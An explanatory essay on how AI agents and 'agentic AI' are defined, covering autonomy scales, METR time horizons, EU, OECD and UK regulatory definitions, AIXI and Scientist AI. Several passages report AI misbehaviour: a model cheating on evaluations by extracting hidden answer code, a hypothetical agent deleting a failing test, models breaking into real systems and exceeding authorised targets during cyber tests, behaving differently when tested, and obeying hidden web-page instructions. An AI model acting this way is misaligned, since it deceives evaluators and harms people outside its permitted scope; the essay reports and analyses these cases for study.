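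The simple method is a workflow because a few lines of ordinary code determine when it retries. It worked well partly because the problems were short and came with tests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning and reflection may help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench. Still, their result is a good reason not to judge a system's abilities by how agentic its design looks.

Control over what happens next is the basis of another scale, from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

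| Level | What the model controls | Use on the payroll bug |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's path | Rewrites the complaint in clearer words |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends the complaint to the payroll team or the software team |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Chooses what to search for in the code |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | Carries out the eight steps with the tools provided |
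| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | Writes and runs any program it finds useful |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, and that developers should not build systems at the top level of autonomy. It is unclear whether that level includes ordinary coding agents. Their table puts any system that creates and executes new code there, and the agent in the example did so when it wrote and ran a test. But elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent that can run code only in a sealed copy of the payroll system would not meet that definition. The second definition is more useful, because what a program can do depends on what it has access to, whether a person or a model wrote it.

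The levels also don't measure impact. A router that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance would be near the bottom of the scale, while an agent that tidies a folder of holiday photos would be near the top. Mitchell and colleagues use the word "agent" freely but doubt that these systems have agency in the philosophical sense, because the systems are not known to have mental states.

### How hard a task an agent can finish

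Neither scale measures how much an agent can finish without help. The best-known attempt to do so comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR gives an agent tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs it six times on each. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

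P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In an invented example where h is 4 hours and b is 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though many people misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour bugs would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because METR's long tasks are ones that nobody could easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The people who set the times are also new to the code. If the programmer who wrote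 the payroll program could repair it in five minutes and a newly hired contractor needed half an hour, the contractor's time would better reflect the difficulty of the repair on this scale.

Time horizons have grown quickly. At the start of 2026, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with those tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too low.

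Some of the growth in time horizons is easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. An improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This affects comparisons with older models more than recent growth, since the newest horizons are far above 30 minutes.

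Cheating is a more serious problem for the measurements. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

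An agent could cheat on the payroll bug by deleting the old test in step 5. The remaining tests would all pass, and the employee might believe the program was working. An agent free to choose its own method can choose this one, so a measure of what it achieves alone has to specify which methods count.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well when success required judgement. In one task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design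 new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

Work inside companies also tends to be messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios depend on Naam's extrapolation, but METR has also found that its agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A time horizon is therefore best understood as a measure of what an agent can do alone on self-contained tasks with clearly defined success.

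### What users let agents do

An agent that could fix the payroll bug alone may not have permission to do so. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval for each action. The employee could read and approve every command in the eight steps, or turn on automatic approval and let the agent work unattended.

Step-by-step approval reduces the agent's autonomy in the everyday sense, because a person can stop it at any moment. It doesn't change the agent's autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, because the agent's next command still depends on what it has found out so far. For example, the agent came up with the second correction, even though the employee had to approve it.

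Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to study how much autonomy users allow agents. One measure was the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025, and over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

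People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| Users of Claude Code | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Someone who approves each command has little reason to interrupt the agent, while someone who lets it run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users therefore seem to have changed how they supervise the agent, not stopped supervising it. Some of the change may have other causes, such as harder tasks.

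Claude Code also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. The payroll agent could have stopped in step 5 to ask whether anyone really works 24-hour shifts.

Anthropic concludes that current models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, partly because the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out. This suggests that trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product mattered as well as the models' abilities. The comparison with METR's figures is weaker evidence because, as Anthropic points out, METR measures tasks by how long they take people. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly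 five hours with a 50% success rate, while the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes. But an agent that worked six times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, not much longer than those turns.

The study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can easily test an agent's work. Users may be slower to trust agents in medicine or law.

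Use has kept growing since then. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, one that depends on the model, the user and the product together. Shavit and colleagues had divided responsibility similarly, among the developer of the model, the company that builds a system on it and the user. In their example, someone asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let it spend money. Any of these changes could have prevented the purchase, but only the first would affect what the model can do.

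### Which context an agent acts in

Permissions restrict an agent as intended only if its environment is what people think it is. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

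If an agent's context is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, the context in these tests included the real systems from the beginning, whatever the instructions said. If the context is instead the setting the agent takes itself to be in, the models were acting in a simulation, and the damage outside it was an accident.

An agent's abilities and the danger it poses should be judged by the setting it actually acts in. If an agent breaks into a real computer, the owner is harmed just as much when the agent's instructions described the computer as imaginary. Scoring these models on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale by the simulated setting the testers had intended would have underestimated them.

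The setting the agent believes it is in is more useful for explaining and predicting its choices. A model that breaks into a computer because it has concluded that the computer is part of an exercise might leave it alone if the instructions described the computer as a hospital's. Philosophers who define action by intention would also care about this difference. An actor who fires a gun that someone has secretly loaded shoots a person, but not intentionally.

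The comparison with the actor is too generous to the models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The models were more like an actor who notices that the gun feels unusually heavy and fires anyway. A definition based only on what the agent believes about its context would miss this recklessness, because being reckless partly means ignoring signs that those beliefs are wrong.

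The two contexts can also differ in the opposite way, when a model treats real work as a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the environment METR was evaluating it in. If a model behaves better when it concludes that it is being tested, its test results will be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers could investigate this by always running the model in the same network, with no outside connection, while varying what they tell it and what evidence it finds. A model that followed the instructions even when the evidence contradicted them would probably repeat the mistake in the incidents.

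OpenAI tested a related tendency after its own incident involving Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Even a model that stays within its limits can do harm if its instructions misdescribe what is inside them, as they did in Anthropic's tests.

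## Official definitions: the OECD, the EU AI Act and British regulators

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "AI systems" and doesn't define agents. A company that sells a payroll program or a coding agent in the EU therefore needs to know whether its product legally counts as an AI system or as ordinary software. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven official and academic frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Several public bodies have begun to define agents in reports and guidance, but they disagree about what "agentic" covers.

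### What the EU counts as AI

Article 3(1) of the Act lists what makes a machine-based system an AI system, and the European Commission explained how it interprets the wording in guidelines from February 2025. These are the main elements:

- Autonomy: the Act covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission takes this to mean some independence from human involvement, which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand.
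- Adaptiveness: a system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a frozen policy can qualify.
- Objectives: these can be explicit or implicit, and it doesn't matter whether they are the system's own.
- Inference: the system must infer from its input how to generate its outputs.
- Outputs that can influence an environment: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions all count, and the environment can be physical or virtual. A chatbot without tools meets this condition because it produces content.

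The inference requirement excludes most software. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules people have written. A basic payroll program and a simple thermostat are such systems. The Commission's guidelines also exclude ordinary spreadsheets, very simple forecasts such as an average of past sales, and chess programs that search ahead and judge positions by rules of thumb without learning from data. The chess exclusion would seem to cover Deep Blue, while AlphaGo would qualify as an AI system because its networks learned from games.

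The Commission's boundary is partly a matter of degree. A program that forecasts sales by averaging past sales uses data to make a prediction, but the Commission excludes it because its performance is so basic.

Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent depends on how closely a program is connected to its surroundings, while the Act's definition of an AI system depends mainly on where the program's rules came from. A thermostat is therefore an agent by their definition but not an AI system under the Act. The Act does cover some programs that aren't agents by their definition, such as AlexNet, whose label for one photograph has no effect on the next.

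Osmond and Jego think the Act's approach suits agents badly. The Act regulates a system partly according to its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They argue that a developer cannot foresee what an agent will do, because the agent works out its own steps. This is true of the exact steps, but the kinds of harm are much easier to foresee. The developer of a coding agent can't predict which files it will open, but can easily foresee that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong one.

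They also object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" because they see an agent's autonomy as a structural feature rather than a level, since a model either runs in a loop or doesn't. But levels are still useful for describing how much an employee supervises a coding agent, which runs the same loop whether the employee approves every command or none.

Another objection concerns responsibility. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Suppose a company takes a freely available language model, builds a loop around it and connects it to a live database. Osmond and Jego argue that the company has changed the system's agency so much that the distinction no longer holds. One could reply that the company has developed a new system and is both its provider and its deployer. That would make it responsible for the loop and the database access,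 but wouldn't settle how much blame the model's developer bears if the model misreads an instruction.

### The OECD's agents and teams of agents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the EU. Its February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares published definitions of agents with that definition, element by element. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input. Russell and Norvig began with perception, which most of the recent definitions seem to leave implicit.

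The working paper distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on the OECD's website, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools where necessary to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing circumstances. Agentic AI "generally refers to" several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods. These systems work in less predictable environments and need very little supervision.

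Suppose someone's washing machine breaks, and they ask a shopping agent for a new one that costs less than £400 and can arrive by Friday. The agent is one language model running in a loop, with a browser and access to the shopper's payment card. It searches several shops, compares the full prices, finds that the cheapest machine is too wide for the kitchen, picks another and buys it. Under the OECD's definitions, this shopping agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI.

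Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025) drew a very similar distinction nine months earlier in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*. They described agentic AI as a "paradigm shift" marked by collaboration among several agents, persistent memory and a changing division of tasks. Their examples of work for AI agents are customer support, scheduling and summarising data, and their examples for agentic AI include automated research, coordinated robots and support for medical decisions. The French computing research institute Inria (2026) cites both this paper and the OECD, and concludes that all the definitions it collected involve orchestrated collaboration between agents.

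Many other writers apply "agentic" to single systems. Chan and colleagues, and the OpenAI researchers who coined "agenticness" as a measure of degree, hold that a single system can be more or less agentic. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* describes software that coordinates "one or more agents", which includes software with only one. If "agentic" applies only to teams of agents, the shopping agent isn't agentic, which will confuse anyone who assumes that every agent is.

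Even people who work with the OECD's definition find it hard to keep to. In September 2026, an OECD working group of government officials published *Governing with agentic AI*. It repeats the definition that involves several agents, but then describes an agentic system as one that can plan steps and use other tools to reach a goal set by a person. The shopping agent fits this second description. The phrase "generally refers to" also suggests that the OECD was recording how people use the term rather than setting a rule.

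Computer scientists already call groups of agents that work together "multi-agent systems", so "agentic" can keep its older use. A word for such groups is useful because one agent's mistake can spread to the others, and the group can cause harm even if each member seems harmless. Agents that set prices might also learn to collude without being told to.

It can also be hard to say how many agents a product contains, as it was for Kenton and colleagues' learning program. Engineers could rebuild the shopping agent as four components: one to search, one to compare, one to pay and one to coordinate the others. All four might use the same language model with different instructions. The product would then be agentic AI in the OECD's sense, although the shopper would get the same washing machine.

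The working paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency. PPC Land reports that the paper treats autonomy as the ability to act without direct human involvement, and agency as a capacity to formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically. A thermostat or a basic self-driving vehicle has autonomy but not agency in this sense. The same may be true of the shopping agent, because the shopper supplied the goal and the whole job takes a few minutes. If so, a system can count as an AI agent under the paper's definition and still lack agency as the paper describes it.

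The paper's four levels of autonomy are more practical. They describe how a system and a person share the decision to act:

| Level | What happens | The shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| No-action | The system recommends, and only a person can act | Lists suitable machines |
| Low-action | The system acts if a person approves | Fills the basket and waits for approval |
| Medium-action | The system acts unless a person stops it | Buys in an hour unless the shopper cancels |
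| High-action | The system acts without human involvement | Buys at once |

Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* discusses agents that order groceries and manage personal finances. It points out that a product's place on such a scale is a design choice, which the developer, the company offering the product or the user might make. The number of agents in the product does not affect its place on the scale.

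### How British regulators describe agents

The British regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications coordinate their work on digital services through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). When the DRCF asked for views on agentic AI in autumn 2025, it described it as AI that can make decisions autonomously and initiate actions "without direct human prompts", and didn't mention teams.

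*The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), a foresight paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), defines AI agents as increasingly autonomous services that can directly affect real-world environments. It defines agentic AI as systems of such agents, citing Sapkota and colleagues. The paper is not a statement of policy, and the forum said it was not trying to agree on a common definition for all four regulators.

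The foresight paper classifies a service as an agent based on what it does, not which technology it uses. An agent takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions. It doesn't need a language model, and the paper includes recommender systems. Many AI assistants can search the web without doing anything else, which isn't enough to make them agents. An agent must use the information it retrieves within a cycle of planning and acting.

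These statements don't fully fit together. A simple recommender that scores each video separately takes in data, decides what to show and shows it, but has no plan. Only some recommenders qualify if an agent must have a cycle of planning and acting. If taking in data, deciding and acting is enough, a thermostat would seem to qualify too, unless the forum's requirement that an agent be an AI service excludes it. The forum left this open, which is easier in a discussion paper than in a law.

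By October 2026, the regulators had narrowed their focus to "personal AI agents". The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announced a joint statement on these products and how existing law applies to them. In November, the DRCF wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market. The word "personal" refers to whom the product serves, not how many models it contains.

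The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial services regulator and one of the four, published its own expectations on 24 November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that when a firm's agent moves from giving information to acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan, the firm must work out which of these activities need the regulator's permission. A company cannot avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities need permission.

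Three versions of the shopping agent show how this works:

1. The agent lists five washing machines with their prices and delivery dates. This is information about household goods, which is unlikely to concern a financial regulator.
2. The agent buys one with the shopper's money. Its developer may be offering a payment service.
3. The shopper can't afford to pay at once, so the agent finds a lender and arranges for the cost to be spread over a year. Its developer may be acting as a credit broker.

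The model, the loop and the browser could be the same in all three. Requiring the shopper to confirm the purchase would lower the agent's autonomy, but the rules might still apply to the developer, since payment services normally act with their customers' consent.

However, the line between informing and acting is only a rough guide to whether authorisation is needed. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may require it. A chatbot without tools could do both. If it told the shopper which investment to sell to pay for the washing machine, its developer might need authorisation even though the chatbot had moved no money.

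The FCA also expects financial firms to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice. A bank can check an agent's limits without knowing whether the agent formulates its own goals.

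### One product under each definition

Osmond and Jego's survey includes two more official descriptions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses "agentic AI" only for an orchestrator that coordinates several agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes it as a system that combines language models with other tools so that it can plan, act and learn. The ICO belongs to the forum that adopted the narrower meaning in its foresight paper.

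The table applies all these definitions to the version of the shopping agent that uses one model and pays by card.

| Source | Category | Does the agent qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI system | Yes | Its model infers outputs from inputs |
| OECD | AI agent | Yes | It uses tools to pursue a goal with some autonomy |
| OECD | Agentic AI | No | It is a single agent |
| EDPS | Agentic AI | No | It coordinates no other agents |
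| DRCF foresight paper | AI agent | Yes | It takes in data, decides and buys |
| DRCF foresight paper | Agentic AI | No | It is a single agent |
| ICO | Agentic AI | Yes | It combines a language model with tools |
| *Agentic AI addendum* | Agentic AI | Probably | One agent is enough if other software governs its tools and oversight |
| FCA | Service that may need authorisation | Possibly | It spends the shopper's money |

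The product meets every definition of an AI agent in the table. The disagreement is almost entirely over whether to call it "agentic", which depends on the number of agents rather than on how the product can affect the shopper's bank balance.

### The risk of setting the threshold too high

Osmond and Jego warn that the narrow meaning could create a loophole. On the scale they use, a Level 3 system has a single model that plans and carries out several steps, without persistence. If regulators define agentic AI as Levels 4 and 5, Level 3 systems in effect get a "safe harbour" from rules that would otherwise apply, even though these systems already have the tools and the loop that make agents risky.

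The shopping agent supports this argument because it could misread the budget, buy from a fraudulent shop or obey an instruction that a criminal had hidden on a web page, all without a second agent. The DRCF's foresight paper describes a system at the insurer Allianz that is agentic AI in the narrow sense, with seven specialised agents working together on claims for spoiled food. A single agent with access to someone's savings probably deserves closer attention from regulators than the Allianz system does.

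But a definition creates a loophole only if legal duties depend on it, and so far very few do. The OECD's working paper and the EDPS's description are not binding, and the EU's AI Act applies to the shopping agent whether or not anyone calls it agentic. The four British regulators agree that existing laws on matters such as data protection and consumer rights still apply to agents. The warning is therefore mainly for people who will write new rules and for companies that copy an official definition into their own safety policies. Such a company could combine four agents into one and truthfully report that it no longer used agentic AI.

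The definition that Osmond and Jego propose instead could raise the same problem. It says an agentic system works "through access to tools, external systems, and other agents". A lawyer who read "and" literally could argue that the shopping agent doesn't qualify as agentic because it has no other agents to work with. Osmond and Jego clearly don't intend this, since they criticise the EDPS for the same requirement, but "or" would have been safer.

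Critics call existing rules both too broad and too narrow, because the rules cover AI that poses no special risk as an agent but miss the engineering decisions that make agents dangerous, such as which tools the model can use, what its standing instructions are and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A large model that only writes text may be less of a concern than a small, old one that can change a database. The FCA covers some of these decisions when it expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls those systems need. It doesn't need a technical definition of an agent to do this, because it already has authority over the firms.

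### Definitions by role and authority

CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from an American national security think tank, describes the opposite danger. Companies use "agent" for everything from a simple script to a system that can start a military operation. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey describes a model that writes sonnets as a rudimentary agent. If a defence ministry orders "agentic capabilities", a seller can satisfy the contract with almost anything, so the ministry may pay for a powerful system and get a chatbot, or get a system with more autonomy than it realised. Testers also can't design one set of tests for such different products. Bent makes a similar complaint, but CSIS proposes a different remedy.

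CSIS wants governments to classify each AI system by its place in an organisation. This follows from the brief's "relational" view that agency comes from the way technology, people and institutions work together, rather than from the model itself or a machine's physical interaction with its surroundings. Testing the model alone would miss, for example, how a system that drafts plans for military commanders can change which options they consider and whether junior officers feel able to object, even if it issues no orders.

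The proposed classification covers six matters. Here they are for the shopping agent, with illustrative answers:

| What to record | The shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Position in the workflow | Finds options, chooses one and buys it |
| Delegated authority | Can spend up to £400 without approval |
| Teaming | Works alone for one shopper |
| Accountability | Shared between the developer, the shop and the shopper, on terms agreed beforehand |
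| Timing | Earlier decisions by designers and shops affect what it finds |
| Human practice | The shopper no longer compares machines |

A regulator could learn much more from this table than from being told whether the product is agentic AI. The £400 limit, for example, caps what a single mistake can cost. The accountability entry is harder to complete, because naming someone as responsible doesn't make them responsible. An army can assign responsibility through its chain of command, but a shopper who has clicked through a long contract may have little idea what they agreed to.

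The classification also can't entirely replace a definition, since someone has to decide which systems to classify. CSIS would require it for new defence programmes that involve "planning, acting, or tool use". That is itself a broad definition of an agent, and a lenient reading of "acting" would include a thermostat. The breadth is less of a problem here than in marketing, because the label only determines who has to fill in the form. Testing then depends on the answers, so a system with high autonomy and access to critical equipment would face realistic scenarios and deliberate attacks, while one that only gives advice could face much less testing.

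The EU's AI Act also defines AI systems broadly, but the Commission's guidelines say that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act. Regulators can still act on a broad definition if they go on to assess the systems it covers. The main drawback is that someone has to examine each product and keep the assessments up to date.

Those answers can change after a product goes on sale. The shopping agent might only list washing machines at first, then gain the ability to pay for them in an update, and a shopper might later raise its limit from £400 to £4,000. A form the developer completed at launch would still describe a product that could only make lists. Albu reports that the FCA expects some products to come within its rules as they evolve, and that it will keep assessing the services agents deliver.

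## Hypothetical general AI: must it be an agent?

A definition can go out of date. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, gives an example from the 1990s. The United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and at first set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

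Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, need a definition of agency that will also apply to future systems. Many of them study problems that might arise with general AI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and want to solve these problems before anyone builds such a system. A definition that required a language model with tools would be no use to them if general AI worked differently.

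The definition also shouldn't imply that general AI will be an agent. Developers may be able to choose whether to build it as one, and people who treat "general AI" and "general agent" as synonyms will overlook that choice.

### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter mathematically describes AIXI, an agent that has unlimited computing power and starts out knowing nothing about its world. Like other reinforcement learning agents, AIXI receives an observation and a reward after each action, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

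An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could in principle compare every policy and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know this, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. In a simplified version without chance events, it chooses this policy in cycle k:

p* = argmax over p of Σ 2^(−K(q)) × (r_k + … + r_m), where the sum covers every q in Q_k

- p is a policy, and "argmax over p" means the policy that makes the rest of the expression as large as possible.
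- q is a possible environment. Q_k contains every computable environment that fits what AIXI has done and observed so far.
- K(q) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates q. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(q)), so simpler environments count for more. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* gives these weights.
- r_k + … + r_m is the reward that p would collect in q between now and the last cycle, m.

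AIXI takes the first action that p* recommends, discards any environments that the response rules out, and calculates again.

Suppose only two environments are left and their shortest programs are 10 and 12 bits long. The simpler environment gets four times the other's weight. Going left would earn a total of 5 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other, while going right would earn 1 and 12. Left scores 4 × 5 + 0 = 20 and right scores 4 × 1 + 12 = 16, so AIXI goes left. If it had already ruled out the simpler environment, it would go right.

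AIXI can explore without a separate instruction to do so. It compares policies over its whole future, so a policy that spends a few cycles investigating can beat one that guesses.

No computer can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. Running it would require the output of every possible program, and some programs run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs, so there is no reliable way to decide when to stop waiting for a program's output.

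Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and gives them a time limit t. Its computation time is of the order of t × 2^l. Even if l is only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, 2^l is roughly 10^30. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a more practical approximation that uses a faster method of prediction and samples possible futures instead of checking them all.

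AIXI is the limiting case of an agent defined only by perception, action and reward. It needs no body, no experiences and no goals of its own making. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably not count it as an agent, however well it performed, because the reward that defines its success comes from outside.

AIXI's formula also keeps the agent and the environment separate, and because AIXI is uncomputable, it isn't part of any environment it can consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore cannot correctly model a world that contains another AIXI.

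The AIXI formula combines two older theories, decision theory and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's theory as a universal, though incomputable, solution to all problems of passive prediction. Without its policies and rewards, AIXI is a weighted collection of possible worlds that can predict what comes next but doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse. In theory, then, a system can be completely general at prediction without being an agent, though adding a rule for choosing actions would make it one.

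### General ability with little agency

A tool AI is a system that helps people achieve their goals without having any of its own. A calculator has no goals, and a navigation app leaves the driver to decide whether to follow its route. A general tool AI could help with almost any problem in this way. If it only answers questions, researchers call it an oracle.

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed a different route to general ability, called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing chips, and some develop new services as people need them. A company that wanted a better battery could get candidate materials from one service and simulations of them from another, and its engineers would choose which to make. Together the services could cover every task, but no single system would pursue a goal across all of them.

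The combination could still be an agent, as with the actor and critic in Kenton and colleagues' learning program. If a company connected its services so that they chose, built and sold batteries without its engineers, the combined system could pursue a goal that no single service had.

The most detailed current proposal is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, base it on three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree:

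- Affordances are the actions available to a system.
- Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one whose designers artificially give one class twice the weight does.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

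Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to escape human control, so removing any one of the three would prevent most such risks. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have very limited affordances and no goals. It has two main components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

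The designers also don't want the system to pick up human goals from human writing. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text in which someone lies or pleads not to be switched off. Scientist AI would instead treat the text as evidence that someone wrote those words. It would separately estimate whether the words are true and why the person wrote them, so it could predict what a liar will do without learning to lie.

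### What the designers have proved

A system with no explicit goal might still develop a hidden one during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) proved in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under certain assumptions, this is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

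They also include a guardrail, which compares the predicted odds of harm when the system answers and when it stays silent. Suppose answering a question about a virus would raise the odds of a specific harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the guardrail allowed at most a tenfold increase, the system would withhold its answer.

A harmful plan would get past this guardrail only if the predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that very few of the predictors that training could produce do this. Training never rewards such coordinated errors, so it does not directly favor predictors that make them. The assumption seems reasonable if each error needs its own unlikely cause, but less so if one flaw can produce many errors at once, for example by making the predictor overlook a whole category of harm.

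The result covers only danger that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or people who deliberately misuse the system. The 2026 paper also specifies what some parts of the system must do, such as the one that separates claims from facts, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for them. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop this approach, with $40 million from donors. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development. There is therefore a mathematical argument for the design, but no evidence yet that a full-scale version would be as capable as existing models.

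### How a predictor could become an agent

The simplest way to make an agent out of a predictor is to put it in a loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answer, and feed the results back to it. The scaffold in a coding agent does essentially this. The whole system could then pursue a goal even if the predictor had none.

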